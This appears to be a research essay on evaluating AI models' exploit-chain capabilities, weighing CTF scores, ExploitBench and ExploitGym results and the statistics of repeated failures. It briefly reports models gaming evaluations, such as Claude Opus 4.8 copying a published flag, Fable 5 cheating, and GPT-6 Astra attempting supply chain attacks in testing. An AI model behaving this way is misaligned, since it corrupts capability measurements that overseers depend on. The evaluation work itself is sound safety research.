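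CTF challenges usually take less time and money as well. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) limited each attempt to $3 of model use, and six models still recovered 1,056 flags in about 1,400 attempts. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, and its successful runs typically took 110 to 200 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call.

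CTF designers add difficulties that a chain builder may never meet, so a model that fails CTF challenges may still have some chance against a browser, even though all four differences make the challenges easier. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) contrasts the classical attacks on encryption that AI can now carry out with puzzles that need custom mathematical tricks or new algebra. Browser exploits rarely need such tricks or algebra. Many cryptography and forensics puzzles test skills that no route to a full exploit chain requires, so a low score on a mixed set of challenges may have little to do with exploitation. Pwn challenges are more relevant, although even they don't test the design-mistake route.

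### What CTF scores predict

Balesni and colleagues want tests to cover every capability in the graph, but they allow gaps where poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. An evaluator who uses CTF scores to conclude that a model can't build full exploit chains relies on this exception. Balesni and colleagues also warn that ability, or the lack of it, often doesn't carry over in a simple way between related tasks.

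There is good evidence that high CTF scores don't guarantee success against real software. Wang and colleagues tested seven models that had done well on existing coding and security benchmarks, including Cybench, but four of them exploited the intended bug in at most 15 of the 898 tasks. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes an agent that dominated CTF competitions, says that such victories don't guarantee equal effectiveness in the real world, and that the gap is "unmeasurable" until better benchmarks exist. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), agents attacked each other's machines while defending their own, and made few successful attacks. Those matches lasted only 20 minutes, so they are weak evidence of what the agents could do with more time.

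Some CTF scores overstate even the ability to solve CTFs. Milner and colleagues examined how models had obtained their 1,056 flags and found that 72.9 per cent came from an executed attack. The models had worked out another 10.9 per cent by reasoning that human reviewers confirmed. The remaining 16.2 per cent had neither kind of support, and most of these flags had been left exposed in the challenge. In one case Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. Milner and colleagues also cite CTFusion, a benchmark on which agents solved 6.3 per cent of challenges from live competitions, compared with 14.4 per cent of an older, reused set.

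These errors do little harm to the rule-out argument, since a model that scores low despite leaks and published solutions is probably weak at the challenges. All-or-nothing scoring weakens the argument more. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that a nearly complete exploit chain gets no credit if the model fails to submit the final flag. That model can therefore get the same zero as one that made no progress.

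The overall correlation between CTF scores and real exploitation wouldn't settle the matter even if someone measured it well. The rule-out argument needs to know how often models that can build chains get low CTF scores. These invented figures for two groups of 100 models show the difference:

| | Chain builders, low score | Chain builders, high score | Other models, low score | Other models, high score | Correlation |
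|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.27 |
| Group B | 2 | 8 | 86 | 4 | 0.70 |

The correlation is much stronger in group B, but two of its ten chain builders have low scores, so a low score doesn't rule out the ability. In group A, the correlation is weak and most models with high scores can't build chains, but none of the models with low scores can either, so a low score does rule out the ability there. Studies showing that strong CTF players fail against real software are about the "Other models, high score" column, but testing the rule-out argument would require looking for models in the "Chain builders, low score" column.

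### A cheap first filter

CTF challenges still have practical advantages. *AgentLSD* (2026) points out that they have an objective test of success and that researchers can give many models the same challenge under the same conditions. Researchers can also change one detail of a challenge while keeping the flaw and its solution the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) argues that well-chosen challenges can be a valuable proxy for real attacks, especially if they include real vulnerabilities or form a series that resembles an attack chain. Each attempt costs a few dollars, which is reasonable for deciding whether a model needs an expensive test.

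A sensible filter would use pwn challenges of increasing difficulty and count every captured flag. A model that can't solve the simplest ones, even with good tools and repeated attempts, is a low priority for browser testing. A model that solves the hard ones should then be tested on production software, because the challenges can't measure ability beyond their hardest level.

This filter now rules out few of the strongest models. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* summarises a February 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The most capable models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones, which the institute had designed to imitate real exploitation. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a wider move towards more realistic tests. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*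 says that benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, but can still confirm that a model has reached a given level. For a frontier model, a CTF test therefore mostly confirms that the harder tests are necessary. The filter remains more useful for smaller and older models, some of which still fail easy challenges.

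## Do models' results follow the expected order of difficulty?

The necessity premise depends on the order in which models acquire skills. If hacking tasks get harder for models in the order people expect, a model that fails the easier tasks will also fail the harder ones. Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, provide a way to check this for parts of a full exploit chain. Their results follow the expected order on average, but often depart from it on individual tasks and between different kinds of software.

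### Five tiers in V8

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to find out how far a model gets with a bug, and not only whether it succeeds. They divided the exploitation of a V8 bug into 16 capabilities and grouped these into five tiers:

1. The model's input reaches the faulty code.
2. The input triggers the bug visibly, for example by crashing the vulnerable version of V8 but not the patched one.
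3. The model builds engine primitives, such as reading and writing memory inside the V8 heap sandbox.
4. It gets past the heap sandbox, with primitives that work on the memory of the whole process.
5. It takes control of what the program does next and achieves arbitrary code execution.

A program grades the capabilities, with no human or AI judge. To check whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader puts a random number in memory and tests whether the exploit returns it. The exploit must succeed in three rounds with different memory layouts to get credit.

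Lee and Brumley tested eight public models and Claude Mythos Preview on 41 bugs, giving each model three runs per bug and up to 300 turns per run. They counted a capability as reached if any of the three runs reached it. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, but Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that the company ran the Claude models and that the benchmark's creators then verified the results.

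The table covers three of the models and gives the number of bugs on which each one reached each tier. The percentages compare each number with the one above it.

| Tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code reached | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Bug triggered | 37 (90%) | 27 (66%) | 24 (59%) |
| Engine primitives | 35 (95%) | 13 (48%) | 12 (50%) |
| Past the heap sandbox | 21 (60%) | 2 (15%) | 0 (0%) |
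| Code execution | 18 (86%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |

For all nine models, the numbers fall or stay level from each tier to the next. The sharpest drop for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 comes at the heap sandbox, which Cheng and colleagues call a "capability cliff". (Lee and Brumley's own text credits GPT-5.5 with one bug past the heap sandbox in some places and two in others.)

Lee and Brumley conclude that this cliff doesn't exist for Mythos Preview. They put its chance of getting past the heap sandbox, once it has engine primitives, at "essentially 1". But they calculated this only for the 21 bugs on which Mythos did get past, which almost guaranteed that result. Over all 35 bugs for which it built engine primitives, the rate is 60 per cent. The rate per run is lower still, since 99 runs produced engine primitives and 41 got past the heap sandbox. So even with three tries, a model that has contributed to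 a full exploit chain failed to get past this one barrier on two bugs in five.

Mythos also needed more turns to reach higher tiers. Among the runs that reached each step, it took 63 turns on average to reach the faulty code, 139 to build the first engine primitive and 206 to get past the heap sandbox. These increases in Lee and Brumley's averages are much smaller than the roughly tenfold rise per step that they describe.

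### How much of the order is built in

Some of this order follows from the definitions. A model that can write anywhere in a process can also write inside the region that the heap sandbox protects, so any model with the fourth tier's ability to write also has the third tier's. The scoring can also hide exceptions to the order. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a run that achieves code execution scores 16 out of 16, so a model that skipped an easier capability would still get credit for it.

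The models didn't have to reach the tiers in order. Lee and Brumley told them in the instructions that a higher capability doesn't require every lower one. In one successful Mythos run that they trace in detail, the model had its engine primitives before it produced the crash that counts as triggering the bug.

Comparisons between models are more informative, because the design doesn't guarantee that the model leading on one tier will lead on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro built engine primitives for 16 bugs, more than any other public model, but never got past the heap sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past it despite building engine primitives for only 13 bugs. Among weaker models, Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 bugs and GLM 5.1 only 13, yet GLM built engine primitives for three bugs and Kimi for none. Ranking these models by their results on an easier tier would have put some of them in the wrong order on the next.

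These reversals don't refute the necessity premise, because GPT-5.5 can build engine primitives, even though it is weaker at them than Gemini. A model that scored zero on one tier and above zero on a higher one would cast doubt on the premise. No model did, but given how the tiers are defined, this only weakly supports the premise.

Which bugs were hardest also depended on the model. The eight public models did best on flaws in WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that browsers run alongside JavaScript. They built no engine primitives from flaws in V8's just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Mythos fully exploited 18 bugs, of which six were in WebAssembly, three were from the compiler group and nine were from an older, mixed group. A difficulty scale based on the eight public models would have put the compiler bugs near the top.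 Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of bug predicts much less once a model can build general primitives reliably.

Human experts also misjudged the order. Lee and Brumley report cases in which experienced exploit researchers expected Mythos to stop well below the tier it reached. In one case, Lee had privately discussed a plan for exploiting a 2023 bug with the developer of an existing exploit, who dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos carried it out. Cheng and colleagues add that Mythos's exploit worked almost every time, whereas the public ones depended on luck.

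If experts overestimate how hard the dangerous task is for a model, the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues propose is smaller than it looks.

### Userspace programs, V8 and the kernel

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, so it can show whether skill at exploiting one kind carries over to another. Wang and colleagues collected 520 tasks from ordinary userspace programs (such as video and encryption software), 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. In the main test, each model had one two-hour attempt at each task, with mitigations off. It received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch.

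The table shows how many tasks each model solved through the intended bug, and what share of the tasks of that kind this was.

| Model | Userspace (520 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Kernel (193 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
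| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues say that difficulty rises markedly from userspace through V8 to the kernel, and they call V8 substantially harder than userspace. The raw counts make V8 look harder mainly because the benchmark has almost three times as many userspace tasks. Measured by the share of tasks solved, Mythos did equally well on both, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better on V8. Most security researchers would assume that a browser's engine is harder to exploit than ordinary programs, but the results of the three strongest models don't show that difference.

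The share of bugs that nobody can exploit may differ between the three kinds of software, which weakens the comparison. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of all the tasks are possible, with no breakdown by kind of software. If the userspace set has a larger share of impossible bugs than the V8 set, these percentages could make userspace look harder than it is.

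The kernel looks harder for every model. Wang and colleagues explain that other processes constantly change the kernel's memory and that many kernel bugs depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control. They consider success against the kernel an especially strong sign of advanced ability.

That makes the top two rows hard to reconcile with a single order of difficulty. Mythos beats GPT-5.5 by 107 to 71 in userspace and by 38 to 27 on V8, but loses by 12 to 22 in the kernel. Each model had one attempt per task, so part of this may be luck. If the two models were equally good at kernel exploitation, a gap of ten tasks or more would still appear roughly one time in ten. The userspace gap is much too large for luck to explain.

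Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single ability scale, on which Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead. The scale is useful for comparing models overall, but it cannot show when the model ranked second overall is the best at kernel tasks.

Kernel tasks require some skill that the other tasks don't. GPT-5.4 solved 53 tasks outside the kernel and Opus 4.6 solved 14, but each solved only one kernel task.

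As on ExploitBench, no model failed every easier task but succeeded at a harder one. All four models that succeeded at a kernel task had also solved at least 12 userspace tasks. But four models are too few to show that exceptions are rare. Even if half of all models that can solve kernel tasks failed every userspace task, a sample of four would include no such model about 6 per cent of the time. The four also come from only two companies, so they may resemble one another more than future models will.

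### Tasks that weaker models solved and stronger ones missed

Comparing the models' successes on the same tasks is more precise. The five weaker models solved 61 different tasks between them, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 both missed four of those.

Mythos missed 7 of the 61 tasks that weaker models solved (11 per cent), and GPT-5.5 missed 14 (23 per cent). These counts follow from Wang and colleagues' other figures. Both leaders missed 4 of the 61. Mythos solved 157 tasks, including 56 that no other model solved and 91 that GPT-5.5 also solved, so the remaining 10 must be tasks that weaker models solved and GPT-5.5 missed. GPT-5.5 solved 120, including 26 that no other model solved and the same 91, which leaves 3 that weaker models solved and Mythos missed.

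The two leading models also each failed many tasks that the other solved. Mythos failed 29 of the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved (24 per cent), and GPT-5.5 failed 66 of the 157 that Mythos solved (42 per cent).

Not all of these misses show a lack of ability. Each model had only one attempt, some attempts ran out of time, and a model that got in through a different bug also counts as having missed the task. The weaker models may also have been lucky, since five of them tried each task. Still, the figures are a reason not to infer much from one failure. If an evaluator had picked one of those 61 tasks as an easy test because even a weak model could do it, Mythos would have had about a one-in-nine chance of failing.

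### The same bugs with mitigations on

Wang and colleagues then turned standard mitigations on and reran the tasks each model had solved. Only three models solved any of them again.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 |

Overall, 29 per cent of Mythos's successes still worked with mitigations on, compared with 18 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 6 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The four models that had solved the fewest tasks with mitigations off solved none with them on. This fits the expected order well, although the kernel results are again an exception. GPT-5.5 has more kernel exploits that work against mitigations than Mythos does, and GPT-5.4 kept its only kernel exploit while losing all 15 of its V8 exploits.

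The models didn't retry the tasks they had failed. In effect, Wang and colleagues made the rule-out argument themselves, by assuming that a model that failed a task with the defences off would also fail it with them on. This was a sensible way to save money, but the rerun can't provide evidence for the argument, because any task that a model failed with the defences off but would have solved with them on is missing from the table.

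There could be a few. The first failure came from a single attempt, and a second might have gone better even with mitigations on. Mythos failed 741 tasks, and if it would have solved 1 per cent of those on the rerun, that would add seven successes to the 45 in the table. Some of the V8 tasks also concern flaws in the heap sandbox itself. Those flaws may be less useful, or useless, in a version of V8 built without the sandbox, so turning it off might not make those tasks easier.

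The two benchmarks show how much the difficulty of a "mitigations off" test depends on which bugs the tester chose. Mythos achieved code execution with 44 per cent of the bugs on ExploitBench, where the heap sandbox and V8's other defences were on. It succeeded on 21 per cent of ExploitGym's V8 tasks, where the defences were off. GPT-5.5's rates were 0 and 15 per cent respectively. Of the two models, only GPT-5.5 did better on ExploitGym's V8 tasks, which an evaluator might have assumed were the easier test.

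Differences in the benchmarks' conditions explain much of this. Epoch AI describes ExploitBench's bugs as known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, whereas ExploitGym's bugs weren't filtered for this. ExploitBench also gives the model the patch and counts the best of three runs. Removing a defence makes a given bug easier to exploit, but bugs tested without that defence aren't necessarily easier than a different set tested with it.

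### Newer models and older research

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, shows the same mismatch between the benchmarks on a larger scale. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives it a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. It solved only 42.4 per cent of the tasks on ExploitGym, according to a secondary account, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If 65 per cent of those tasks are possible, the middle of Epoch AI's reported range, Astra failed about a third of the possible ones. Yet noze also cites expert assessments that Astra, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. A model can thus come close to the hard end of a full exploit chain and still fail hundreds of tasks in which the bug is supplied.

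Familiarity with the bugs may be part of the reason. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the perfect score combines five attempts per bug, and reports OpenAI's warning that earlier exposure to the bugs may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug but got in through a different one it remembered. According to noze, Astra scored 39 per cent on a version of ExploitBench with bugs from June to August 2026. The new bugs may be harder, but if memory explains much of the drop, the order of difficulty for a model depends partly on what it has read. No scale based on human skill accounts for that, so a model might exploit a famous, difficult bug and still fail on an obscure, simple one.

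Models can also improve at one stage of an attack while still lagging other models at another. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 became better at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Epoch AI finds that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery is harder to establish because earlier models were already good at it. A model's score on one of these skills is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

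The ranking of models is sometimes more consistent across tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Researchers have also found outside security that models' results generally follow the expected order of difficulty, with exceptions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several families of language models on questions of varying difficulty. The models generally did better on questions that people found easier, but even the largest models made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

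In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired each question with a strictly harder version and measured how likely a model that could answer the harder one was to answer the easier one. GPT-4 was the most consistent, at 92.2 per cent, so it failed about 8 per cent of the easier questions whose harder versions it could answer. Sometimes irrelevant details distracted it, and sometimes it misread the question. Stronger models were usually more consistent, though not always.

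Current models may make fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-4, which is now very old, but they still make them. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. Fable 5 ranked in the middle of the company's table, with secure solutions to only 19 per cent of the tasks, but these included four tasks that no earlier model had solved. It must therefore have failed some tasks that the models above it could do. Compagna also recorded more timeouts and more cheating than with any other model, so the low score may partly reflect how Fable 5 worked as well as what it could do.

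### How large v may be

Neither benchmark contains a full exploit chain, so neither measures v, the chance that a chain builder truly can't do the easier task. The results still help set an upper limit on v, because the failure rate observed for a chain builder includes both v and e, the chance that the test missed the ability. Apart from sampling error, v should be no larger than that rate.

Mythos Preview comes closest to being a documented chain builder. On a test of one randomly chosen ExploitBench bug, Mythos would fail to trigger the bug 10 per cent of the time, to build engine primitives 15 per cent of the time and to achieve code execution 56 per cent of the time. These rates limit v for a test with one particular bug. A capable model is far less likely to fail a test that uses many bugs and counts success on any of them.

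Near proxies are the same work with obstacles removed. For these, the most relevant failure rates are GPT-4's 8 per cent on easier questions and Mythos's 11 per cent on tasks that weaker models had solved. Both rates include failures due to bad luck as well as inability. A reasonable guess for v is about 0.05, and 0.1 would be cautious. The guess applies only if the task is an easier version of what a chain builder has to do.

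Distant proxies are tasks that require partly different skills, such as exploiting userspace programs when the concern is kernel exploits, or a mixed set of CTF challenges when the concern is browser exploits. The evidence on these is thinner, and the plausible range for v is wider. On ExploitGym, the two leading models failed 24 and 42 per cent of the tasks the other solved, and which model did better depended on the kind of software. For a single distant task, a range of 0.1 to 0.4 seems fair. For a broad set, v is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since every model that succeeded on kernel tasks had also solved some userspace tasks.

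With the invented figures used earlier (a 20 per cent chance beforehand that the model can build a chain, e at 0.05, and 90 per cent of other models failing), these guesses imply that the probability that the model can build a full exploit chain falls to between 2.6 and 3.9 per cent if it fails a near proxy. If it fails a distant one, the probability could be as high as 11 per cent.

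## How much do repeated failures prove?

The estimates in the last section put e, the chance that a test misses an ability the model has, at 5 per cent. A single try rarely justifies a figure that low, because a model may fail a hard task in most runs and still succeed in a few. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gave OpenAI's model o3 the same piece of Linux kernel code 100 times, and o3 found a known flaw in eight of the runs. With more code to read at once, o3 found that flaw in only one run of 100, though in another of those runs it found a flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. A tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43 per cent chance of missing the known flaw in the first case and a 90 per cent chance in the second.

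### The upper limit after zero successes

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true success rate were above the limit, more than 95 in 100 such tests would include a success. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is about 3/n when n is above about 30.

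An attacker who makes k tries at the limiting rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(k/n). The table gives this probability for 1,000 tries.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | almost 100% |
| 350 | 0.85% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
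| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If a model failed all 350 of its tries, its success rate could still be as high as 0.85 per cent. (Anthropic made roughly that many runs in a test on Firefox, but this result is hypothetical.) At that rate, 1,000 tries would almost certainly include a success. Even an attacker who made only as many tries as the testers could have a 95 per cent chance of success. To bring that possible chance down to 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 times as many tries as the attacker.

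These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But zero successes can also make two models look more different than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found Heelan's known flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it in none. The upper limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true rate is 2.95 per cent, so the two models could be almost equally good at finding the flaw.

The upper limit is sometimes wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a simulation with a true success rate of 1 in 70, or 1.43 per cent, that produced 256 failures in a row. This had about a 2.5 per cent chance of happening, and the formula would have put the upper limit at 1.16 per cent, below the true rate. The bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, did worse. It gave an error band of zero width, because every resample contained only failures. The paper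 therefore does not treat an observed rate of zero as proof of impossibility.

### Counting tries and counting bugs

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Fresh runs on one bug can meet this condition, but the limit then applies only to that bug. Another bug may be much easier, and no number of tries on the first would reveal that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own success probability and treats performance on a fixed benchmark and performance on a wider population of tasks as separate quantities to estimate.

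*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how much tasks can differ in difficulty for a small coding agent. The agent succeeded in about 20 per cent of its runs. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, about 21 of 128 tasks would have stayed unsolved after eight runs each, but 83 did. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight runs at each of those 83 tasks, and 76 remained unsolved.

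Testers therefore have to count tries and bugs separately. Here are four ways to spend 350 tries, all of which fail:

| Design | Limit on the success rate per try at any one bug | Limit on the share of bugs the model would exploit in that many tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bug, 350 tries | 0.85% | 95% |
| 10 bugs, 35 tries each | 8.2% | 26% |
| 35 bugs, 10 tries each | 26% | 8.2% |
| 350 bugs, 1 try each | 95% | 0.85% |

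The limits in the last column hold only if the testers drew the bugs at random from the group they want to describe.

On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 never achieved code execution in three runs on each of 41 V8 bugs. If the 123 runs are treated as independent, the upper limit on its success rate is 2.4 per cent. If each bug counts as one try, the limit is 7 per cent. For any single bug, three failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 63 per cent. It would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-5.5 couldn't achieve code execution in V8 at all, because it did so in three ExploitGym tasks with mitigations on, although the bugs and conditions were different.

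*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models on 15 tasks, with five tries at each. It found that error ranges calculated over tries are typically about 1.5 times narrower than ranges calculated over tasks. Using the narrower ranges is like claiming more than twice as much data as the testers have. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that evaluators often overlook how tries are grouped within tasks, and so overestimate or underestimate what models can do.

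A fault in the test can also make many tries fail. If a tool the model needs is broken, 350 tries may all fail for that reason, and the testers would learn little more from them than from one.

An attacker's tries also don't have to be independent. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that each try starts fresh and has a fixed chance of success, and they note that this excludes methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts. An attacker can keep a model's notes and half-finished exploits from one try to the next, which may raise the success rate above any limit calculated from fresh tries.

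### One exploitable bug is enough

An attacker can succeed with a model that fails on most bugs. Suppose a model can reliably exploit one bug in a group of 40 and none of the others. Its average success rate is 2.5 per cent, but an attacker who tries the model on all 40 will get a working exploit. Testers who choose 10 of the bugs at random will miss the exploitable one 75 per cent of the time. They would have to test 38 to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

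Averages mislead even more when a chain has several stages. Suppose a chain needs one bug for each of three barriers, and the model can exploit 2.5 per cent of the bugs at each. Multiplying the averages gives a chance of about 1 in 64,000 of getting past all three. But if the attacker has 100 bugs to choose from at each barrier, the chance that the model can exploit at least one is 92 per cent per barrier and 78 per cent for all three, assuming the bugs are independent. These figures do not include the chance that the model fails to join the exploits into a chain.

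Testers with a limited number of tries should therefore spread them over many bugs before repeating any. Suppose only one of the 40 bugs is exploitable, and each try at it has a one in five chance of success. With 40 tries, testing each bug once gives a 20 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 15 per cent for four tries at each of ten bugs and 2.5 per cent for 40 tries at one bug. With 400 tries, testing each bug ten times raises the chance to 89 per cent, while testers who stay with ten bugs can't get above 25 per cent. If experts can tell which bugs look most promising, it is even better to test those first, because an attacker would do the same.

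### Estimating success from partial progress

If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, direct testing takes about 1/p tries on average to produce one success. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods that need fewer tries because they use partial progress to estimate a low success rate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete these tasks, so the paper could compare the estimates with success rates from 100 full runs per task.

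For the milestone method, testers divide a task into steps that the model must complete in a fixed order. They start the model at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, using either a human-written solution or an earlier successful run. They then multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before).

A full exploit chain might involve taking control of the renderer, escaping the process sandbox and gaining kernel privileges. If a model completed each step in 10 per cent of runs, the chain's estimated success rate would be 0.1 per cent.

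When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the model got every step right in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell within the method's error range for nine of ten tasks. But the true rate was above that range for seven of the ten when only the final answer had to be right, as in most real uses. In a scavenger hunt through a set of folders, for example, the method estimated 39 per cent and the model succeeded 79 per cent of the time. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1 per cent and the true rate was 3 per cent. The method misses solutions that skip a step or take the steps in another order. Exploit chains allow many such solutions, so the method is likely to underestimate success on them too, which could lead evaluators to rule out a capability the model has.

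*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of cyber tasks, allows a rough check, although it wasn't designed for one. Models had to find a bug, write an input that crashed the program, and then repair the code. In a separate test, they received the crashing input and only had to make the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a crash in 24.9 per cent of the full tasks and made 82.3 per cent of the repairs in the separate test. Multiplying these rates gives 20.5 per cent, close to the 19.2 per cent of full tasks in which the model stopped its own crash and the repaired program passed its tests. Across the five combinations of model and harness, the product ranged from 15 per cent below the observed rate to 32 per cent above it.

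The definition of success made a larger difference. Opus 4.5 also fixed the benchmark designers' intended bug in only 7.6 per cent of its full tasks. A tester who counted only those fixes would have recorded less than half of the successful repairs. These tasks are far easier than a full exploit chain, and the comparison doesn't show how the method performs when success is very rare.

### When every milestone fails

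If the model fails every run at some milestone, the simple formula gives an estimate of zero, so testers need an upper bound instead. Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a four-step task, and each model failed all ten runs at every step. They reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what the same record implies about an agent that keeps trying. The answer depends on how much progress a failure destroys. If the agent makes B attempts, each at one of k steps, and has the same small chance p at every step, its chance of completing the task is approximately

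- B × p^k if each failure sends it back to the beginning
- (B × p)^k ÷ k! if it keeps every step it has completed.

For the Gemini record, they calculated that an agent could make 185 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence, if every failure sent it back to the start. If the agent kept its progress, the limit was only 10 attempts. By the same calculation, an agent that kept its progress could have up to a 47 per cent chance of completing the task in 40 attempts, the number the testers made with each model.

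Someone developing an exploit chain usually keeps their progress. A working renderer exploit stays on the attacker's disk while the model works on the process sandbox, so the lower number of attempts is more relevant. An attack on a live target is different because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that their limits do not hold if the model can skip a step, if the prepared starting points differ from those it would reach on its own, or if a hidden factor affects several steps. Suppose a task has two steps, and the model completes both when it has a certain insight and neither when it doesn't. If it has the insight 5 per cent of the time, it completes the task 5 per cent of the time, but multiplying the success rates of the two steps would give 0.25 per cent.

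### Runs with an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that a model can't complete even in steps. At each turn the model writes N possible continuations, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. Picking number i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

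Højmark and colleagues used 16 continuations per turn and three runs per task. The estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were always too low. On a simple task of repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the method estimated 0.4 per cent. The estimate was so low because each turn at least halves it, even when almost any continuation would work.

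The method would greatly underestimate a model's chance of building an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview's successful runs on ExploitBench typically took at least 110 turns. Even if an expert had accepted the model's first suggestion every time, the method would have put the model's chance of success below one in a billion trillion trillion. Expert help can reveal rare abilities and show where a model gets stuck, but the method's estimate shouldn't be used to rule out an ability.

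### Forecasting from a small test to a large attack

Another approach is to forecast rare successes from the pattern of more common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how readily the most dangerous of many thousands of queries would make a model misbehave, using only a few hundred. They measured the probability p that each query produces the behaviour, converted it into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores:

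log(1/n) = a × score + b.

The line gives the expected score for the most dangerous of n queries. To apply the method to exploits, testers would replace queries with bugs. Suppose the best of 100 bugs gives a success rate of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the best of 1,000 gives 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in bugs. The forecast for the best of 10,000 bugs is therefore 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180.

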